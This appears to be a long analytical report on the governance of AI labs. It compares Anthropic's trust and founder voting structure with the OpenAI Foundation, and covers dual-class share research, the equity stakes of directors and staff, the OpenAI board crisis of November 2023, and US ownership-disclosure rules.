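Zinner noted that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. This may weaken the trust's majority. If someone inside the company holds that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats. The founders control the vote for another three, so the person in the seventh seat could decide any dispute between the two groups.

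Delaware law generally requires a company's board to approve a merger before the stockholders vote on it. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could therefore refuse to put a sale to a vote, and the founders could vote down a sale that those directors supported. No outside investor could force a sale at any price. Most changes to the company's charter also need board approval and then a stockholder vote.

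The trustees also choose their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

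The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power to elect directors, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. She therefore learns in advance whom the trustees want to appoint, but the notice requirement does not let her veto their choice.

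### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trustees have a majority of the board only while one of those groups supports them. That would also explain why Anthropic gives its employees a separate class of shares with no financial value.

The cover page of the prospectus is consistent with his reading but does not confirm it. There, Anthropic says that the employees' Class E shares have votes on "certain limited matters" and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Both phrases leave room for an override without describing one. Whether one exists depends on the charter's rules for changing Class T, which are covered in later sections of the document.

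An earlier version of the charter contained an override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of that version, quotes the thresholds. Stockholders needed either 85% of the ordinary voting power or the separate agreement of three groups: the founders, the holders of at least half of the Series A preferred stock, and the holders of at least 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, normally becomes ordinary stock when the company lists, so Anthropic needed a new rule. A joint vote of founders and employees would be a natural replacement. That makes Mowshowitz's reading plausible, but it does not establish how large a majority of employees the founders would need.

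An override would give Anthropic a way to deal with trustees who had become incompetent or captured by an outside interest. Without one, a small group that appoints its own successors could choose most of the board indefinitely. But employees who hold options would not be neutral in a dispute about safety, because they and the founders would lose money if they let the trustees stop a profitable launch.

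### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct control than the trust because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group, while the trust appoints four of seven directors. The foundation would still choose the whole board if new share issues cut its 26% stake to 20%.

The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model without replacing any directors first. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. It agreed that OpenAI Group's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. An attorney general can also take a charity's directors, including the Foundation's, to court if they abandon its purpose.

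The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, but this power is of little use because the two boards consist mostly of the same people, who would have to vote to replace themselves. When the restructuring closed, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

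Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation has money at stake. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors would have to weigh that loss against the danger of the release, as would a founder who had pledged his shares to charity.

### Refusing profitable but dangerous work

The argument for insulating leaders from shareholders is that it lets them turn down money. Suppose a lab's chief executive wants to hold back a model for six months because it helps people build weapons, and the delay would cost $100 billion in market value. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company could either elect directors who promised to release the model or sell their shares to a bidder who would, but Anthropic's shareholders could do neither.

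Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. According to NDTV Profit, the company might delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose.

Leaders who are insulated from dismissal still have their own financial reasons to go ahead. Each Anthropic founder owns about 1.8% of the company, so the six-month delay would cost each of them about $1.8 billion on paper.

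Leaders who are free to refuse shareholders may not use that freedom. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and would want the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's leaders might answer that stopping alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. If so, competition limits them even when shareholders cannot.

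Critics also argue that insulating leaders from shareholders protects leaders who are wrong. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Based on 2025 ownership, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.4 billion of the full amount, and shareholders who could not have outvoted him would bear the other $15.6 billion. In this case, the activists wanted more caution than the founder did.

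Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reply that it splits control between two bodies, while Zuckerberg and Musk each control their companies alone. If Amodei made a terrible mistake, three of his co-founders could not protect him from a board chosen mainly by the trust. This reply is good if the trust can act without the founders' consent, so Mowshowitz's claim about the override is very important. The founders at least have to persuade one another, since any four of them can outvote Amodei within the LLC.

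The trust itself faces the same criticism, because shareholders cannot remove the trustees. The legal scholar Jesse Fried made this argument about Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to give it an independent board. Several American states sold Unilever investments held by their pension funds because of a decision by that board. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever, and "couldn’t easily be removed". He thought the arrangement was so ill-considered that nobody would copy it, but OpenAI then did something similar.

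OpenAI's experience suggests that a board can be weak even when shareholders cannot remove it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 gave way to pressure from staff, Microsoft and other investors, though no shareholder could vote them out. A company that loses nearly all its researchers is worth very little, even to a charity that controls it.

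Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening. Although the companies' formal structures differ, Anthropic's staff could threaten to resign just as OpenAI's did. Anthropic employees' equity is now far more valuable, so they would have more to lose from a crisis.

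### What happens to dual-class companies as they age

For decades, researchers have studied companies whose shares carry unequal votes. Most of their work measures how much these companies are worth to shareholders, which is only part of what a lab such as Anthropic is trying to protect.

According to Jay Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The unequal votes may not have caused the difference. Investors accept weak voting rights from a company they badly want to own, so founders of the most promising companies are the most likely to get extra votes.

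In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick tried to separate the effects of insiders' voting power and their financial stake. The two rise together in a company with one class of stock, but they can be measured separately in dual-class companies. Using American companies from the 1990s and early 2000s, they found that a company's value was higher when insiders had a larger share of its profits and lower when they had a larger share of its votes. Because companies choose their own share structures, they also tried to correct for that choice by using features such as whether a company was named after a person to predict which ones would be dual-class. The estimates were similar, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

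If that pattern applies to AI labs, the gap between founders' voting power and their economic ownership is a warning sign. The gap is about 48 percentage points for the Anthropic founders as a group, about the same for Zuckerberg at Meta, and about 37 points for Musk at SpaceX. If the Anthropic founders gave away 80% of their shares and the votes that go with them, they would own less than 3% of the company but still direct about 52% of the votes.

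The effects of dual-class shares also depend on a company's age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies had higher valuations than similar single-class ones when they listed, but that the advantage disappeared after about six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found that young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as their single-class counterparts, but that older dual-class companies fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker.

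A founder's special knowledge is probably most useful while the business is new. Later the industry changes, the founder grows older or loses interest, and shareholders cannot replace him. Meanwhile, he often sells shares, which shrinks his financial stake. This explanation fits the data, but successful companies also tend to become less exceptional with age, whatever their voting rules.

These findings are the main argument for an expiry date, or "sunset", after which every share has one vote. Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, reported in a 2018 speech that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent dual-class stock traded at a significant discount to those whose charters included a sunset. That year, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, asked the American stock exchanges to require sunsets within seven years of listing. In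 *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed letting the other shareholders vote to extend the arrangement when it expired, so a founder who was still doing well could keep control by persuading them.

Fisch and Solomon (2019) objected in *The Problem of Sunsets* that any fixed time limit on a founder's extra voting power is arbitrary. A good founder could lose control just as a long project was about to succeed, or take risks to raise the share price before the deadline. They preferred sunsets that depend on events, such as the founder's departure.

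Meta listed in 2012, so a seven-year limit would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019. For Anthropic, the date would be November 2033. Its Class F share instead expires when fewer than three founders remain, and the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. An AI lab has a reason to resist a calendar date, because nobody knows whether the most dangerous decisions will come before or after 2033. But the same uncertainty makes it risky to promise control to the seven founders for as long as three of them stay.

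### A founder who has sold every share

Neither Meta nor Anthropic lets a founder sell all his shares and keep his vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg loses the extra votes attached to his shares when he sells them. At Anthropic, a founder must keep at least 2% of his shares to vote in Founder LLC, so he could give away 98% and still vote.

For Amodei, 2% is about 4.7 million shares, or about 0.036% of the company, worth around $460 million at the first day's closing price. If four founders each held only the minimum, they would together own about 0.15% of Anthropic and could direct 50.1% of its general votes.

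The table shows what a decision that lowered Anthropic's value by $100 billion would cost one founder.

| What the founder has kept | Part of the company | Cost to the founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the shares held after the listing | 1.8% | $1.8 billion |
| 20%, after fulfilling the pledge | 0.36% | $360 million |
| 2%, the minimum | 0.036% | $36 million |
| Nothing | 0% | $0 |

A founder loses the same amount whether the company lost the $100 billion by wisely refusing to release a dangerous model or by making a foolish acquisition. A founder near the bottom of the table therefore loses little by doing the right thing, but also loses little by being careless with other people's money. If he also owned a large part of a company that wanted to sell something to Anthropic, he would have almost no financial reason to refuse a bad deal.

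Anthropic also deliberately gave its trustees votes without matching ownership, because it wanted people with no financial interest in the company to choose most of the directors. But trustees serve one-year terms that the other trustees can decline to renew, while a founder in the LLC has no fixed term. The founder got his vote because he helped start the company, and the trustees got theirs because other people judged them to be independent.

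Anthropic could have asked its founders to keep more of their equity. A 15% minimum would still have let every founder fulfill the 80% pledge, and would have prevented any of them from directing the votes with almost no financial stake left.

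## Equity held by directors, trustees and staff

Directors can dismiss the head of a lab, and staff can make the lab nearly worthless by leaving. Both groups have less reason to act if they would lose money by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to ensure that some of their overseers had no financial stake, but both pay their staff in equity.

### OpenAI's 2019 rule for directors

OpenAI's 2019 rule allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where financial interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

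The board then had eight members, so at most three could own part of the company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever both eventually did. The charitable foundation of another director, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, was among the first investors. Hoffman could not keep its gains, but OpenAI did not explain whether such a stake counted toward the limit.

The voting rule depended on somebody deciding when interests "may conflict". Almost every large decision at an AI lab affects what investors will earn, including when to release a model and how much to spend on safety research. If the phrase was read broadly, directors with stakes could vote on very little, but a narrow reading would have excluded them only from votes on payouts.

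When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had six members. Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to remove him. Even if the rule had excluded Sutskever, the outsiders were a majority of the four directors without direct stakes, the other being Altman.

OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with a warning in a large purple box. Everyone who signed agreed that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

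### What replaced the rule

The October 2025 restructuring removed the capped stakes that the old rule covered. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps its power over the company's board for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they do not work for OpenAI and the board judges that they have no relationship or interest that could compromise them.

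The 2019 rule depended on whether a director held a stake. Under the 2025 test, the board judges whether its own members are independent, so a director could apparently own shares and still count as independent if the other directors thought the holding too small to matter.

The other replacement is the duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, wanted to keep the company's "pecuniary interests" from diluting its safety mission, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won and called this duty the most important.

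The new rule is in one way a weaker safeguard than the old one, which kept directors with stakes out of the vote. Those directors can now vote but must ignore their stakes. Outsiders could check compliance with the old rule from a list of who owned what. They can rarely tell what a director had in mind, although minutes and emails may come out in a lawsuit. The new rule is also broader, because it binds directors who have no stake but worry about the company's finances.

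The present board may have fewer owners than the 2019 board did. OpenAI lists eleven Foundation directors and describes all of them as independent except Altman, who has no direct stake. It has not published the other ten directors' holdings, if they have any.

A director's other business can also depend on OpenAI, even if the director holds no equity in it. Bret Taylor, the chairman, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents that run partly on OpenAI's models. He has said he would recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlap.

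Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charity in a coalition critical of the deal, objected that the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), she said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". OpenAI had already partly addressed this objection by promising that within a year a second director, in addition to Zico Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board.

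### Trustees without a stake, directors paid in stock

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it went further than OpenAI's 2019 rule by barring every trustee from having a financial stake in the company. It called the trustees "financially disinterested" and said it had designed the arrangements to insulate them. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Anthropic says the trustees now consult the company when they choose new members. One of the original five, the researcher Paul Christiano, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

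Anthropic's trustees may not hold shares in the company, but their charities could receive donations from its founders and staff. Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the first trustees also included the heads of Evidence Action, a global health charity, and Effective Ventures, which supports effective altruism projects. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion more. Much of the money will probably go to causes like these. A trustee whose charity hoped for a grant would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the donors. The ban on holding shares does not remove that incentive, though no public evidence suggests that it has influenced a trustee.

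The trustees' main power is choosing most of Anthropic's directors, and the company pays its outside directors in stock. In 2023 Anthropic listed stock pay among the ordinary features of corporate law and practice that push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. The trust was meant to counterbalance those pressures. The amounts in the prospectus, as Financial Express reported them, are small next to the founders' holdings. The table values these amounts at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

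| Director | Shares | Value | Other interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 9,410 | $0.9 million | A donor-advised fund he set up might buy up to $300 million |
| Christopher Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | 9,410 | $0.9 million | He and his wife might buy up to $3 million through a trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | 176,050 | $17.1 million | None listed |
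| Yasmin Razavi, partner at Spark Capital | 0 | None | Spark's funds hold Anthropic shares |

Hastings, whom the trust appointed, is Anthropic's lead independent director. His 9,410 shares are restricted stock units worth less than $1 million, which is unlikely to affect a billionaire's decisions. The fund's possible $300 million purchase would amount to about 3.6 million shares at the offering price of $83, or 384 times as many as he holds himself.

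The fund's interest was not binding, and the prospectus did not count its shares as his. But if the fund bought shares, a rise in Anthropic's share price would give it more money for the charities he recommends. As with the founders, how much this matters depends on how much he cares about the causes. Buying shares also differs from receiving them as pay, because a director who recommends the investment presumably expects the price to rise.

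Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, according to The Standard. A 10% fall in the share price would cost Narasimhan about $1.7 million and Liddell about $90,000, not counting any shares bought in the offering. Narasimhan's whole Anthropic holding is worth less than the roughly 19 million Swiss francs Novartis paid him for 2024, so he could afford such a loss if he voted for a delay, though he would notice it.

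Razavi's zero is the least informative figure in the table. She helps run the firms that manage several of Spark's funds, but has formally disclaimed beneficial ownership of what the funds hold. Partners in a venture firm usually share in its profits, so she may gain far more from a higher share price than the directors who own shares. But she came to the board from an investor, and nobody presents her as financially neutral.

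### The staff revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's 2019 rule left the outside directors free to act against investors. The board used that freedom on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. He said only one member of the management team had known in advance, as Fan and Nguyen recount in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

The board gave no examples to support its charge that Altman had not been candid. Investors and executives pressed for his return over the weekend, but late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

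On Monday, staff published a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate both men. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting to remove Altman and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal.

Many of these employees were about to get a chance to sell some of their equity. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the price in a sale earlier that year. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general that Altman's departure had put the sale at risk.

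An engineer whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect it to be worth about $3 million, and to receive some of that in cash within months. If the sale collapsed, she would hold rights she could not sell, in a company that had lost its leader and might lose most of its researchers.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and is still a director, although Public Citizen wrote that the directors who had tried to remove Altman were dismissed. Microsoft received an observer's seat, which it gave up the following summer. The share sale went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

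### How much did money matter?

Staff had other reasons to be angry. They had just lost a popular chief executive, and the board would not tell them why. Shear, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In their letter, staff also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

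The directors had a point on paper, since every employee with a stake had signed documents that put the charter ahead of their stake's value. But many staff believed they were the ones carrying out the mission, so a plan that ended with all of them at Microsoft looked to them like abandoning it. Toner later said employees had heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the company's collapse, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some had signed the employee letter under pressure from colleagues, and that few really wanted to work for Microsoft.

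Some evidence counts against a purely financial explanation. Recent hires with little vested equity also signed, and leaving would have put the signatories' equity at risk. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their compensation, but he did not say whether that included what they would have made from the share sale. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman against his own financial interest, so his stake cannot have decided everything he did that week.

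Still, the letter only threatened departures, and its demand, that Altman return to a company still intact, would also save the sale. Because every motive favoured signing, the number of signatures cannot show which one mattered most. Money probably explains why so few people dissented better than it explains why the others were so angry. An employee who privately thought that the directors might be right had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, and the board had given no explanation that might have outweighed it.

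The staff's power over the board did not come from their equity. *Artificial Intelligence*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, credited Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return, and suggested that OpenAI might already have drifted far from its initial commitments.

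## What must be disclosed, and what is known at each lab

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 knew little about his investments, and the public knew even less. No US law requires people to publish what they own just because they run an AI lab. How much outsiders can learn depends mostly on whether the lab is a charity, a listed company or a private one, and on whether anyone has sued it.

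### The nonprofit tax return

Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that most US charities must file an annual form with the Internal Revenue Service, which makes it public. This form, Form 990, lists every director and officer with their pay from the charity and its related organisations, and is the source of the pay figures for OpenAI's founders.

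With the usual extension, a charity whose year ends in December has until the following November to file its Form 990. Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, on 17 November 2025. The New York Times reported on the next return at the start of December 2026, according to Slashdot. The return's $140.2 billion figure for the OpenAI Foundation's shares was by then eleven months old. At the $852 billion valuation of early 2026, a 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion.

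The form omits stakes such as Brockman's and reveals few business dealings with insiders. A separate schedule covers those dealings, but it generally includes transactions with another company only if insiders and their families own more than 35% of it. Altman owned about 31% of Helion, so the schedule would not have covered its electricity agreement with OpenAI even if the charity had signed it directly.

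Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that the forms are a poor fit for OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit reported $4,433 in contributions and $7.6 million in grants, and it controlled a company that investors valued at $157 billion that autumn.

The form is better at showing what a charity gives away. The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a Chinese article about the new return, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

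Nonprofits must also release their original application for tax exemption to anyone who asks. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reported that OpenAI's application showed a $10 million loan from Altman.

OpenAI would have to disclose more if the IRS classed its Foundation as a private foundation, the category that covers most charities funded by one family or company. Private foundations must list their investments individually and may do almost no business with insiders. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

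### The prospectus

The public usually learns who owns a private company when it files a prospectus. US rules require the prospectus to include a table of the shares beneficially owned by each director, each of the highest-paid executive officers, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock.

Companies can delay this disclosure by first submitting a draft confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, in a notice that did not give a price or a number of shares. The founders' holdings became public on 26 October, 147 days later and 24 days before trading began. The rules require only 15 days between the public filing and the start of formal meetings with investors.

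If OpenAI abandons its listing before filing publicly, the draft it submitted in June can stay private for good.

A prospectus discloses little about what a company's leaders own elsewhere. It must list the other public companies whose boards a director has recently sat on, but not the director's investments. Anthropic's prospectus gives the exact number of Anthropic shares Dario Amodei holds, but it would not normally have to mention a stake he held in, for example, an AI chip start-up, unless Anthropic did business with that start-up.

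### Deals with insiders

A listed company must describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a holder of more than 5%, or one of their close relatives has a "material interest". A company going public must describe such deals from about the previous three years in its prospectus, then update the list every year.

The rule exempts an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, sitting on its board, or both. If OpenAI had been listed throughout, the exemption would have mattered a great deal:

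- Altman owned about 31% of Helion, so OpenAI would have had to describe their agreement.
- He owned 8.7% of Reddit shortly before it listed, according to Reddit's own prospectus. The exemption could have covered the data deal, despite the $60 million or so he gained when the companies announced it.
- His $633 million stake in Stripe was less than 1% of that company.
- He sits on the board of Merge Labs but owns none of it.

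OpenAI could describe such deals anyway, and its lawyers might advise it to if Altman had negotiated them personally. But if the prospectus did not mention a conflict, an investor could not assume there was none.

The rule also covers only past deals and deals the company currently proposes. OpenAI turned down the $500 million investment in Helion, so it would probably never have had to describe the proposal. The public knows about it because people talked to The Wall Street Journal.

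### After the listing

Listed companies send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting, with an updated table of holdings and the pay of the top executives. Meta's shows Zuckerberg's share of the votes. Anthropic's first proxy statement should come in 2027. Anthropic did not check the "emerging growth company" box on the cover of its prospectus, so it cannot use the lighter pay disclosure that the law allows smaller newly public companies.

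Directors, executive officers and owners of more than 10% of a class of voting stock must also report their trades within two business days. Investors could therefore learn within days that Anthropic's finance chief had sold 830,000 shares on 27 November.

Since 2023, insiders have had to report gifts of shares just as quickly, which will make it easier to check the Anthropic founders' 80% pledge. If Amodei gives 50 million shares to a donor-advised fund, the public should know within days. But the fund need not disclose when it sells them or which charity receives the money. A founder who is neither a director nor an executive officer might not have to report gifts.

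People who own more than 5% of a class of listed voting stock must file a separate report. Those who may try to influence the company must file within five business days of crossing the threshold. People who owned their shares before a listing generally have until 45 days after the quarter ends, which would be mid-February 2027 for Anthropic.

Anthropic had about 7.4 billion Class A shares after listing, so the 5% disclosure threshold was about 370 million shares, worth $36 billion at the first day's close. No founder has that many. The seven founders together hold about 22% of Class A, and people who agree to act together count as one holder under the rule. But Financial Express noted that each founder keeps control of his or her own Class A shares, so lawyers could disagree about whether the seven count as a group. Amazon and Google hold most of their Anthropic stock as Class N, which generally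 doesn't count toward the threshold because it has no vote.

### What private companies owe the public

An American company that has not listed its shares can usually keep its ownership secret. After raising money, it files a short notice that gives the amount raised and lists its directors and executive officers. Its charter, which is public if the company is incorporated in Delaware, gives the number of shares it may issue in each class but not who holds them.

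A company with 2,000 shareholders of record must start reporting to the SEC even if it never lists. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards that limit, so a lab can give stock to thousands of staff and stay private.

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on its progress toward its public purpose. The company need not publish the statement or include what anyone owns. Business Standard described the requirement as an annual report to shareholders and the public, which is more than the statute requires.

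Ownership registers meant to catch money launderers do not show the public what founders own. A federal law of 2021 required many companies to tell the US Treasury, in confidence, who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. It exempted most large businesses, and a rule of March 2025 effectively suspended the reports for American companies, according to McCarter & English, a law firm. New York passed its own version for limited liability companies, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have extended it to companies formed in the United States, according to Mondaq's *New York LLC Transparency Act Takes Effect With Limited Scope*. The state keeps the reports in a database closed to the public, according to Cogency Global's *New York’s LLC Transparency Act Part II*. A founder who holds lab shares through an American LLC would not have to report under either law.

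Listed investors do not always disclose the size of their stakes in private labs either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, although it had booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on the investment in a single quarter.

Some other countries and regulators require more disclosure. British private companies must name their shareholders in a public register, and China's company register shows the owners of many private firms. In the United States, SpaceX had to tell the Federal Communications Commission about its large owners when it applied for satellite licences, which made Musk's stake public years before the company listed.

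### Testimony, exhibits and leaks

Most of what the public knows about the holdings of OpenAI's leaders came out in other ways. Brockman disclosed his stake under oath. Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, says the list of Altman's holdings in nine companies was a court exhibit, but the value of his Reddit stake came from documents Reddit filed with the SEC for its own listing.

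The exhibit can be used to check what outsiders had pieced together before the trial. In 2025 two watchdog groups published their "best guess" at Altman's portfolio in a collection called the OpenAI Files. TechYes' *The openai files will help you understand how sam altmans company works*, a repost of an article from The Verge, named six of the companies on their list: Retro Biosciences, Helion, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI. Four of the six later appeared in the exhibit. The other two may have been mistakes, or the exhibit may have used a narrower definition of doing business with OpenAI. The groups could not tell that Altman's stake in Helion was worth more than all the others in the exhibit combined.

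Reporters found information that was not in the exhibit or any filing. Business Today noted that nobody had previously reported the link between Altman's husband and the rocket company Stoke Space. Such discoveries depend on someone being willing to talk, so they are weak evidence of how many similar links remain hidden at OpenAI or at labs that attract less attention.

Leaked documents are the least reliable of these sources. The supposed 2026 OpenAI cap table has no confirmed origin, and a convincing spreadsheet is easy to fake. Brockman's figure deserves more weight because he gave it under oath and Musk's lawyers had every reason to challenge it. Still, a trial is a haphazard way to inform the public. This one happened because Musk sued, and it covered the questions he cared about.

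### Anthropic before and after October 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders knew as little about Anthropic's ownership as about OpenAI's. Amodei had said on a podcast that the founders' shares were roughly equal. Anthropic's public charter showed how many preferred shares each funding round had created, but not who owned them. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* noted that legal filings had revealed Google's stake of about 14%.

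The details came out over about two months. In September The Information, citing a person close to the company, put Amodei's stake at roughly 2%. On 28 September Reuters reported on a copy of the draft prospectus, which revealed Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times. The public filing of 26 October gave each founder's share count as of 30 September. Mint's *IPO* pointed out that the filing gave no price, so nobody could say exactly what the shares were worth. An amended filing later corrected McCandlish's total, and the final price came on 18 November.

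The earlier reporting was accurate about Amodei's stake, which was close to 2% of the company before it issued new stock in the offering. The filing added details that insiders had not told reporters or that reporters could not confirm, such as the founders' options and the donated shares that Amodei can still vote. Readers also have more reason to trust the filing than an anonymous source, because Anthropic and its directors are legally liable for serious errors in it.

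The founders' investments outside their own labs remain mostly unknown. Outsiders now know far more about Amodei's stake in his lab than about Altman's stake in his, but they know much less about Amodei's other investments than about Altman's, because nobody has called Amodei to testify in court.

### Twelve labs compared

The table gives the most recent well-sourced figure for each head. "Economic stake" is a share of the company's value.

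| Lab | Head | Economic stake | Votes | How the public knows | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | None directly; a "tiny" indirect interest | None as a shareholder; one board seat | Sworn testimony and his own statements | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | About 1.8% | 1.6% personally, and one of seven votes on a further 50.1% | Filing (prospectus) | November 2026 |
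| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% | Press reports | Before the 2026 listing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 14% | About 61% | Filing (proxy statement) | Spring 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Unknown | Unknown, but tiny | No filing covers him | December 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Unknown | Unknown, but tiny | No filing covers him | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% | Control | Press reports based on company records | Early 2025 |
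| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | About 8% | Unknown | Press estimate | September 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | December 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | Unknown | Reportedly a deciding vote on the board | Press reports | 2025 |
| Zhipu (Hong Kong) | Liu Debing, chairman, with co-founder Tang Jie | Smaller than their votes | Roughly a third, with their associates | Press reports of its prospectus | Before the January 2026 listing |
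| MiniMax (Hong Kong) | Yan Junjie | Normally at least 10%, with any others holding extra votes | Larger than his economic stake | Listing rules and share structure | January 2026 |

The four unknown stakes belong to two employees of very large companies and two founders of private American start-ups. US law does not require any of the four to publish a figure.

### Heads who work for a parent company

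Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He now runs Google DeepMind as an employee of Alphabet. Alphabet reports the holdings of its directors and top executive officers, and he has not been among them, so the public does not know how much Alphabet stock he has. Even $1 billion of it would be 0.025% of a company worth $4 trillion. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs and raised $600 million in 2025 from investors including some outside Alphabet. The British register would list any shares he held directly in Isomorphic's British company, but not unexercised options.

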